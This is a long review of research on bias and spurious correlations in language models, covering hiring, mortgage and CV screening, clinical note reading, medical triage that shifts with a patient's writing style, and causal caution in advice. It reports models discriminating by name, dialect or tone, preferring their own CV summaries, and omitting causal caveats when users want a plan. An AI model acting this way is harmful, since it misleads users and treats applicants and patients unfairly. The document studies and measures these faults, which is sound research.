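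Some of these associations are false. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that online images and text present women as younger than men, though the US census shows no systematic age difference between them in the workforce.

Other correlations are true on average but uninformative about the person in question. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested models on processing mortgage applications and found a systematic bias in how they link non-English names with foreignness. People with such names may well be more likely to have been born abroad, but if the application states that the borrower is a US citizen, the name adds no information about their citizenship.

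An association can also be unlawful or unfair to use even when it improves predictions. US lenders must ask mortgage applicants about their race and ethnicity, but as *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) explains, the law forbids them to base the decision on the answer. Features that are correlated with race but also measure something relevant are harder to judge. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) suggests that credit scores, income and down payments are a particularly large obstacle for minority applicants, but reports no known precedent against using them.

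### Women's ages in generated CVs

In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations. The prompts differed only in the occupation and the applicant's name, which was one of 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the model made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with a graduation date 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less relevant experience.

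The model then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but among young applicants women scored above men. The scores are weaker evidence of bias than the invented ages, because the CVs also differed in experience, which a fair recruiter would take into account. Still, if someone used the model both to write CVs and to score them, it would give women less experience and then mark them down for it.

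### Dialect and writing style

Linguists study prejudice against ways of speaking with the matched-guise technique, in which people judge speakers who say the same thing in different accents or dialects. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which *Nature* later published. The models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but did not show this prejudice when the text mentioned race explicitly. A developer who tested the models only with explicit mentions of race would have missed it. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result does not show how current ones treat the dialect.

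In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a related test on newer systems, using 1,000 US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that combined different ages, levels of education, social classes and places. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, then decided whether the customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money.

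Older, college-educated and higher-status styles led to slightly more generous remedies. The differences were reliable, but the rate of monetary remedies never varied by more than 0.5 percentage points between styles. Yet when Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the decision about money differed in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases.

These results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs get different decisions, 27 in favour of the older style and 23 in favour of the younger one. Older writers then have an advantage of only 0.4 percentage points, although the wording changed the decision in 5% of pairs. A customer who loses money because of their wording has a reason to complain even if the system treats every group equally on average.

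Some of the rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, but decisions also varied among the rewrites that neither model flagged. All three systems reacted at least 49 times as strongly to deliberate changes in the relevant facts as to changes in style, so they were not deciding mainly by tone. The study did not test African American English, so it cannot show whether the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found has disappeared.

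### Names and colleges on CVs

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this method to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, they wrote pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

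GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the White name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names. Results for gender followed a similar pattern, as these five models show:

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
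|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | no clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

With this many models, the gaps of 0.37 and 0.18 could be due to chance. Among the later models, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. It also changed its answer in about 15% of the pairs. Many of those changes cancelled out, and some might have occurred with any change of name, as with the style changes in Priest's complaints.

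Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. This is plausible for OpenAI's models, but one model from 2023 is not enough to establish a general trend.

Other findings are also mixed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes higher scores for women as widespread, but cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it screened applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which CV-screening systems reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older hiring software. The direction of the bias probably depends on the model and the task.

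A model that treats names equally in a short test may not do so in an employer's actual software. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The models now favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%, even though the prompts still told them not to discriminate.

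The racial bias was hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a bias of 6–9% if they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that last test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The bias was about as large after the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates.

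Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race that would remain on an anonymous CV. They removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges.

A college can also suggest prestige or a particular kind of education, so the preference for the colleges does not by itself prove that the models responded to race. The researchers used a separate set of examples to find a pattern in the models' internal calculations that was associated with race. Neutralising that pattern also reduced the preference for the colleges, which is stronger evidence that the models responded to race.

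### CVs written by a model

A CV's style can also reveal which software an applicant used. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common. Each model read a CV without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. The model then compared its summary with the original, without seeing the rest of the CV, and chose the one it judged stronger.

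After adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the researchers measured a bias of 67% to 82% in the larger models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A bias of 82% means the model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, a difference of 82 percentage points, if both were of equal measured quality. The preference persisted when the models only polished the original summary, which is how many applicants use them.

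The paper calls this self-preference, but the models preferred their own text to that of other models much less consistently. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. A general preference for model-written text may therefore explain much of the result. In either case, the style is a poor guide to how well someone would do the job.

In simulated competitions for four interviews, a model screened ten CVs, five with summaries written by people and five with summaries written by the model itself. Applicants with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The summary might matter less in real screening, where the software would normally process the whole CV.

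### Mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested whether names affect mortgage approvals. They created 1,500 pairs of applications with the same credit score, income, loan amount and other relevant details. One application in each pair had a name associated with Black Americans, and the other had a name associated with White Americans. Google's open 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence.

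The names still produced different patterns inside the model, and the difference grew through most of its layers. To test whether this information could affect a decision, the researchers averaged the difference, multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's calculations. When they shifted applications with White names towards the pattern for Black names, nearly all the approvals became denials. Shifting in the opposite direction had much less effect. In a Qwen model, the opposite direction had the larger effect.

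An artificial signal this strong does not show that an ordinary name would change a decision. But the researchers also had another model search for prompts that would make Gemma treat the groups differently, and that model induced significant bias against applicants with Black names without openly asking for it. Equal approval rates under one prompt are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment by a lender that uses a different prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found with hiring.

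### From word associations to decisions

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, studied whether the associations in a model predict its decisions. Between May and July 2025, they tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two from DeepSeek. The tests covered gender, race, socioeconomic status, health conditions, religion and types of healthcare.

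In the association test, a model assigned each word in a list, such as "reliable" or "non-compliant", to one of two groups. The score is the share of positive words assigned to the group the stereotype favours, plus the share of negative words assigned to the other group, minus 1. A model that followed the stereotype for 80% of both positive and negative words would score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and random assignment would score about 0. The average score was 0.61 for race and 0.38 overall.

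In the decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then judged them. For example, it had to choose which of two patients, one White and one Black, was more likely to follow medical advice. About 66% of the valid decisions followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The prompts gave no evidence about either patient but required a choice, so the figure does not show how often a model would make such a judgement without being asked to choose.

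The researchers then paired the tests and analysed whether the association score predicted the decision. For DeepSeek's standard chat model, it did in all six categories. According to the article's abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the reported numbers show the opposite. For gender, a 1-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 0.055, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 5%. For race, it multiplied the odds by 0.166.

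Jia and colleagues acknowledge this inverse relationship in their results and suggest that strong bias triggers the models' safety training, while weaker bias goes unnoticed. Someone may also have accidentally reversed the scale of one of the variables. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

Comparing the categories does not support a simple link between association scores and decision bias either. Religion had the highest decision bias despite a low average association score of 0.18, while socioeconomic status had the lowest decision bias despite a high association score of 0.56.

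Even a clear positive link would not show that the associations caused the decisions. The same names appeared in both tests, so something else about the names or the wording could have affected both answers. A link would still help auditors if they could use a quick word test to predict where a model is likely to decide unfairly. To establish cause, researchers would have to change the associations and see whether the decisions changed, as in the experiments that planted correlations. Jia and colleagues reduced the associations by telling models to be impartial, but they measured the effect only on the word test. The experiments that altered the internal calculations of hiring and mortgage models come closer to establishing cause because they measured the decisions themselves.

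### Whether people are less biased

One objection is that human recruiters and lenders are biased too, so a biased model could still be an improvement. Some evidence supports this for hiring. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, in which White names had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo had a larger gap, but most of the later models had a smaller one, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap.

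The comparison is rough because the companies and the models judged different applications and called back different shares of applicants. An earlier experiment in Boston and Chicago found a gap of about 3.2 percentage points in callback rates. Because few applicants got a callback, this gap meant that applicants with White names received 50% more callbacks.

In lending, some models have done worse than people. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had five models set mortgage rates and compared the racial gaps with those in real loans. An earlier study had found a raw gap of 0.131 percentage points in real loans, or about $390 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. With a simple prompt, three of the models had a gap at least this large. A longer prompt with more financial details usually reduced the gaps, but four models still had larger gaps than the one that remained in real loans after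 similar adjustments. The longer prompt stated the applicant's race outright, which a lender would have no good reason to do.

Real lending decisions are also an uncertain standard for comparison. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* found that adjusting for the available financial details roughly halved the racial gaps in denials among US applications from 2018 and 2019. The remaining gaps may reflect discrimination or differences between applicants that the data did not include.

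Xu and colleagues compared people and models more directly by having both judge the same pairs of summaries. The 18 people they recruited chose the better summary in each pair without being told who had written either one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries, even where the people preferred the human-written ones. The participants were not professional recruiters, but the result suggests that models can add biases that people do not share.

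People and chatbots sometimes have similar biases. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 people to estimate the average age of workers in various occupations. Those who had just found an online picture of a woman in the job gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had found a picture of a man. The task was too different from writing CVs to show whether people or GPT-4o mini were more biased.

A model's bias can also affect far more applicants than one recruiter's. Someone whom a prejudiced recruiter rejects may do better at the next company, but if both companies use the same biased software, the applicant faces the same bias again. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court has not decided whether they did. According to Gao and colleagues,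 virtually all Fortune 500 companies use the software.

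## Medical advice that changes with irrelevant details

When a model misjudges a patient because of an irrelevant detail, the mistake can enter the patient's medical record, and the next doctor may take it for a fact. The invented clinic's model, which classed smokers as drug users even when their notes recorded that they denied using drugs, is a simplified example of a weakness that researchers have measured in real models. Other experiments have tested whether a model's advice changes when patients report the same things but write differently.

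### Drug use that nobody recorded

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell from a hospital note if a patient uses drugs. The notes came from a collection of 4,405 anonymised descriptions of patients' habits and living conditions. A made-up example in the same style reads, "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use." The model had to find any mention of drugs and classify it as current use, past use, or none or unknown.

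The researchers concentrated on patients whose notes record no drug use. If the model wrongly reports current or past use for *FP* of them and correctly reports none for *TN*, the false-positive rate is

*FP* / (*FP* + *TN*).

Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, given only instructions, had a false-positive rate of 66.2% for patients whose notes recorded current or past drinking and 28.8% for other patients. For smoking, the two rates were 61.1% and 29.8%, and for patients who both smoked and drank, the rate was 73.3%. Even the lower rates are high, so the model probably had trouble reading the notes in general. In the invented clinic, poor reading also allowed smoking to outweigh the patient's denial.

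Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the model again to test whether they had caused the errors. The false-positive rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, which supports a causal effect. But this drop of 11 percentage points accounts for less than a third of the 37-point gap between drinkers and other patients. Other differences in the notes may account for some of the rest, since many still mentioned smoking and doctors may write differently about patients who drink.

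The model made this mistake more often about men. Among drinkers, the false-positive rate was 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women, while among the other patients it was almost the same for both. A smaller Llama model fine-tuned on such notes showed a similar gap, but Alibaba's Qwen, with 72 billion parameters, made the mistake more often about women who drank. The percentages fit a group of 104 men and 41 women, so small that the Llama gap is only borderline evidence of a real difference. If the gap is real, it could reflect a true statistic, since men who drink may be more likely than women who drink to use drugs, but the model's task was to report what the doctor had written.

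### What the remedies achieved

Sakib and colleagues tried several remedies. They gave the model three worked examples, then up to eight, and added a warning never to assume that one behaviour implies another. They also asked for step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuned the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the false-positive rates for Llama 3.1.

| Model and remedy | Drinkers | Other patients | Smokers | Other patients |
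|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| 70 billion, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| 70 billion, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 20.0% |
| 70 billion, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| 70 billion, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 billion, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 33.7% |
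| 8 billion, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36.4% | 7.3% |

Every remedy reduced the errors, but the gap between drinkers and other patients was harder to close. It was 37 points when the model had only instructions and 35 with the warning. Although the warning described exactly the mistake the model was making, most of the improvement for drinkers seems to have come from the model reporting drug use less often in general. The gap for smokers narrowed more, from 31 points to 18, but three examples alone narrowed it just as much.

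Step-by-step reasoning did best with the large model, cutting the gap for drinkers to 27 points. The paper compares the 33.8% rate with reasoning to the 66.2% rate with instructions alone. This overstates the effect of reasoning because the reasoning prompt also contained the three examples. Compared with the examples alone, reasoning lowered the rate by about 14 points.

Fine-tuning a small model reduced the share of drinkers it was wrong about from more than half to a third. But the training notes came from the same source as the test notes, so a hospital with different patients or writing habits might see less benefit. Training on medicine in general didn't solve the problem. Med42, a medical version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, had a false-positive rate of 66.9% for drinkers when given three examples, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary Llama.

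Sakib and colleagues did not report how often the models missed real drug use. A model that answered "none" for everyone would have a false-positive rate of zero, so a remedy that only made the model more reluctant to report drug use would look like a success. A hospital would need to know the rates of both false positives and missed cases before choosing a remedy. The models date from 2024, and none were commercial chatbots.

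### From exam questions to patients' messages

Language models do well on medical exams, but part of that success may come from recognising familiar answers. In a 2025 experiment cited in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", and the models' accuracy fell substantially. A model that worked out each answer should have rejected the remaining options and chosen the new one. But the altered questions are harder, because they require enough confidence to reject every diagnosis or treatment listed, so a good doctor might lose some marks too.

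Unlike exam questions, patients' messages also contain typing mistakes, apologies, exaggeration and hedging. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages in nine ways while trying to preserve the medical facts. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedging, colourful language or exclamation marks, inserted typos or extra spaces, and put the text entirely in lower or upper case. Some changes represented groups of patients, such as hedging for people with health anxiety, and typos and extra spaces for people with limited English or little experience of computers.

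The messages included 61 questions from a set of cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions. Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, which its developer built for medicine) answered three questions about each patient:

- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient see a clinician?
- Does the patient need a test, a referral or another medical resource?

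MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. The paper's figures are in percentage points, and they appear to count every change in the answer about managing at home, in either direction. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, as with the rewritten complaints about financial companies, so advice to self-manage may have risen much less.

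*The Medium is the Message* separately measures reductions in care. On the question about managing at home, these reductions rose by 6.5 points with colourful language, 3.6 with extra spaces and about 1 with typos, though the rise for typos could be due to chance. Errors resulting from reduced care rose by 5.9 points with colourful language. The models therefore sometimes told patients to manage at home because of how the patients wrote, but less often than the headline figure suggests.

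MIT News reports that the models made about 7 percent more errors for female patients, but in the paper that figure is an average for messages with extra spaces, given as one example of a gap between men and women. MIT News adds that the models were more likely to tell women to manage at home even after the researchers had removed every gender marker. The models may have responded to how women write, but the women in the collection may also have had different complaints from the men.

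*Sense and Sensitivity* reports a test that helps to separate these explanations by swapping the patient's gender in the same message. Most of the accuracy gaps between male and female patients were too small to be reliable. The clearest exception was Google's medical model MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men on whether the patient needed a visit. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases originally about women. Much of the gap must therefore come from the cases or their wording, not from the model treating a patient differently because the text calls her a woman.

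### Whether doctors react in the same way

An irrelevant detail might sway a doctor too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students and four models the same three questions about 800 case descriptions, made from 200 originals. The models were again GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a version of Palmyra-Med. Three students judged each description, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

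The paper's measure, mutual information, doesn't establish its conclusion that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. It is zero if the two answers are unrelated, but it is also low if someone gives nearly the same answer to every case, because there is then little to predict. The models almost always recommended a test or other resource and almost never recommended managing at home, so their mutual information could be low even if the changes rarely affected their answers.

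Measured by mutual information, a student who changes some answers after the rewrite can look steadier than a model that changes none. Suppose a model recommends a test for 98 of 100 patients and gives each patient the same answer after the rewrite. The mutual information between its answers before and after is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). Now suppose a student recommends the test for half of the 100 patients and changes ten answers after the rewrite, five in each direction. The student's mutual information is about 0.37.

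*MedPerturb* also found a case where people changed their answers more than the models did. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn case descriptions into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then into summaries of what the patient had said. When given the summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and recommended about 20% fewer resources. The summaries may have left out important symptoms. If so, the students were right to change their answers, and the models should have done so too.

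*Sense and Sensitivity*, published in September 2026, is a stronger test because it used practising physicians and measured accuracy. It covers 6,232 scenarios, made from 1,954 cases by swapping or removing gender and, for messages from patients, by adding hedges or mild intensifiers such as "really". Ten physicians judged 2,454 of the scenarios, with three independent opinions on each. The majority opinion on the original version of each case served as the correct answer.

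On the original versions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84–86%. When the patient wrote colourfully, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, and physicians' accuracy fell by about 5 points on the same two collections of messages.

Some of these losses may not be mistakes. A doctor might reasonably take a patient's pain more seriously if she writes that her arms really hurt, rather than just that they hurt. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the rewrite. This removed 9% to 27% of the cases with a change of tone, depending on the question and the type of change. The table gives the effect on the remaining cases, averaged over all four types of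 rewrite.

| | Accuracy on all original versions | Change after rewriting, where physicians' advice was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

GPT-4o's loss of 3.6 points is not directly comparable with the earlier 10.1, which was for colourful language alone. On the cases with stable advice, GPT-4o lost about 5.4 points with colourful language, so roughly half of the original loss remains when there is good reason to think the medical situation had not changed.

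The restriction makes the models' changes easier to interpret, but it also guarantees that the physicians will look consistent, because the researchers kept only the cases where the physicians' majority opinion had not changed. They did not select cases this way for the models. The comparison on all cases, with losses of 5 and 10 points, is therefore better evidence that physicians are less sensitive to tone than GPT-4o. If anything, it overstates the physicians' sensitivity. Each physician's opinion on an original message helped determine the correct answer for that message, but different physicians judged the rewritten one, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would lower their score even if the tone had no effect.

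The hedged messages come closest to the case of the woman with the headache, who apologises and wonders whether to sleep on it. When patients hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether they needed to see a clinician fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, and Qwen's fell from 93.0% to 73.1%, even though the physicians' majority advice stayed the same.

Of the five models, MedGemma lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy had less room to fall. On the original messages, it was already less accurate than a program that always gave the more common answer.

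All five models are older than the leading chatbots of 2026, and the researchers tested them with prompts that required a yes-or-no answer. A consumer chatbot could ask the patient how bad the pain is or when it started. Such questions might prevent some errors, though *The Medium is the Message* found that altered messages also reduced accuracy in simulated conversations with GPT-4 and the other models it tested.

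### Too little care or too much

*The Medium is the Message* warns that models keep patients at home when they should see a doctor. *MedPerturb* and *Sense and Sensitivity* report that models recommend too much care. The same research group at MIT led all three studies, which differ in several ways:

| | *The Medium is the Message* | *MedPerturb* | *Sense and Sensitivity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, Llama 3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med | GPT-4, Llama 3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma |
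| Human judgements | best-rated clinicians' answers from existing datasets | 36 medical students | ten physicians |
| Model that changed the tone | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Llama 3 (8 billion) | GPT-4o |
| Finding on care | less care after the message changes | more care than the students recommended | more unnecessary care than physicians, especially after the message changes |

The two studies from 2025 measured different things. They used nearly the same models and drew on the same two collections of patients' questions, so the choice of model explains little of the difference between their findings. *MedPerturb* compared the overall level of care that the models and the students recommended. The students recommended managing at home about 37% more often, which must mean percentage points because the models hardly ever recommended it. *The Medium is the Message* measured how each model's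 advice changed from its own baseline.

Both findings can be true of one model. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients need to see a doctor and a model sends 90. After someone adds typos to the messages, it sends 86. The model still recommends too much care, but less than before. A model that sends nearly everyone to a doctor has little room to recommend more care, so any large change in its advice has to be towards less. If any of the four patients who now stay at home needed a doctor, the typos have harmed them.

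This does not fully reconcile *The Medium is the Message* with *Sense and Sensitivity*, which reports that unnecessary care often became more common after the rewrites. The results may differ because the newer models respond differently or because the rewrites were different. The instructions for colourful language in *MedPerturb* called for exclamations and expletives such as "wow", while those in *Sense and Sensitivity* allowed only one or two intensifiers per sentence. A patient who writes "wow" may seem less worried than one who writes that the pain is "really" bad.

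It is also possible that rewriting mainly makes the models less consistent. Suppose a model correctly sends 60 patients to a doctor and keeps 40 at home. If a change of tone reverses one answer in ten at random, 6 patients miss care they need and 4 get care they don't need. Researchers who count only missed care will conclude that the model recommends too little care, and those who count only unnecessary visits will conclude that it recommends too much. This probably explains part of the conflict, since *Sense and Sensitivity* reports model errors of both kinds.

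In one example, a patient with stomach pain, diarrhoea and constipation suspected that a spicy lunch was the cause. Physicians saw no need for a test, and at first none of the five models recommended one. When the patient wrote that the lunch was "possibly spicy" and "could be contributing", all five recommended a test or another resource.

In another example, a cancer patient had found it difficult and painful to swallow for a week. Physicians wanted to see the patient and order a test or referral, however the message was worded. When the message instead mentioned "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" to be a side effect of treatment, four of the five models stopped recommending either.

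## What a chatbot says about causes, its reasons and its confidence

A patient who gets worse advice because she hedged doesn't see the advice she would have received otherwise. She can still ask the chatbot whether one thing really causes another, why it recommends what it does, or how sure it is. The answers can be useful, but they don't rule out a spurious correlation.

### Whether the chatbot points out that a link may not be causal

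Suppose a company has 200 project teams, and half of them use a planning tool. Teams with the tool finish on time in 82% of cases, compared with 58% for the others. A manager asks a chatbot whether every team should get it. Unknown to the manager, experienced team leaders tend to like the tool and also tend to finish on time:

| Team leader | Uses the tool | Teams | On time | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
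| experienced | yes | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| experienced | no | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| new | yes | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| new | no | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The tool makes no difference to either kind of leader. Researchers distinguish the share of on-time teams among those that happen to use the tool from the share that would result if somebody gave it to everyone, which they write with "do":

*P*(on time | tool) = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

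*P*(on time | do(tool)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

The weights differ because 80% of current users have experienced leaders, compared with only half of all teams. The company already finishes 140 of its 200 projects (70%) on time. A manager who expected 82% would buy 100 more licences in the hope of finishing 24 more projects on time, but the number would stay at 140.

A good adviser would point out that the figures do not show whether the tool helps, and ask who uses it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether four models do this. Each of six scenarios described a correlation between a firm's use of AI and a good result, such as lower labour costs, without enough evidence to show that the AI caused it. One prompt asked the model to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for management advice.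 An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a common cause or reverse causation. After the model gave its advice, Okumura asked it to reconsider its judgement from a causal perspective.

| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
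| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a separate run, in which 7% to 18% of the first answers were cautious. Almost all the cautious answers came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the matter. When the user wanted help proposing, explaining or carrying out a decision, only 1 answer in 200 was cautious.

The high scores on the academic question are unsurprising, since the prompt asked about causes. The recovery after one follow-up is more informative, because the follow-up did not name any of the problems that the models then identified. The models could evidently recognise a weak causal claim, but they usually didn't mention the weakness when the user wanted a plan. The exact percentages are less certain. Okumura used only Japanese prompts about AI in business and limited most answers to about 1,000 tokens, which may have cut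 off some late caveats. Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own, although Okumura also graded 50 of them and agreed with it on 45.

The user's framing also affected older models. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) asked three models for catchy news headlines about 100 absurd coincidences, such as one between Will Smith's films and electricity generation in Kosovo. GPT-4o-mini implied a cause in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower rate, close to the 22% that an earlier study found in press releases written by people. All three models implied a cause more often when the user wrongly described the finding as causal. However, asking for a catchy headline invites exaggeration, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave when giving ordinary advice.

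### Seeing a cause where there is none

A model that writes carefully about causes could still misjudge the evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave the same three models lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing who had received a treatment and who had recovered. In all 1,000 scenarios, recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. The models rated the treatment from 0 (did not work) to 100 (worked perfectly). GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33.

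A doctor would rightly consider other evidence about the established drugs in some scenarios, such as paracetamol for fever, but the models rated invented drugs no lower. The models may also avoid the ends of a scale, which could explain a rating of 10 but hardly an average of 76. They date from 2024, and newer models may count better.

Newer models still rate ambiguous events as strongly connected. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. One task presented pairs of events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge of emails and a decision about a promotion. On a scale from 1 (no connection) to 7 (the strongest connection), with 4 meaning uncertain, people gave an average of 4.3 and GPT-5.2 gave 6.2.

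GPT-5.2 did respond to evidence. Its rating fell to 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, and rose to 7.0 when records showed that a coworker had influenced the promotion committee. But it rated a coincidence almost as highly as documented influence. It is debatable whether 4 is the right rating for a suggestive coincidence, but GPT-5.2 differed from people either way.

Another of the tasks is harder to interpret. Participants read about two communities of animals, one with 18 good and 8 bad deeds and the other with 9 good and 4 bad, and chose a teammate from one of them. The proportion of good deeds is the same in both, so Mai and colleagues treat a preference for the larger community as an illusion. People chose the smaller one 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 12%. Yet a slight preference for the larger community is defensible because there is more evidence about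 it. Someone who starts by treating every possible rate of good deeds as equally likely would estimate the rate at (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 67.9% for the larger community and (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 66.7% for the smaller. Because participants had to pick one community, even this small difference could lead them to choose the larger one much more often.

A control experiment avoids this objection. The researchers reduced the larger community's record to 16 good and 8 bad deeds, which lowers its estimate to 65.4% and makes the smaller community the better choice. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. Asking models to reason step by step helped on some tasks, but the nine models still rated ambiguous events 11% higher on average than people did.

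### High scores on causal tests

Developers and researchers also test causal reasoning with formal problems, and current models seem to do well on them. In an early test, Corr2Cause, models had to judge which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), seventeen models scored close to chance. Models fine-tuned on the test's own examples did well until researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, which showed that the models had learned a shortcut.

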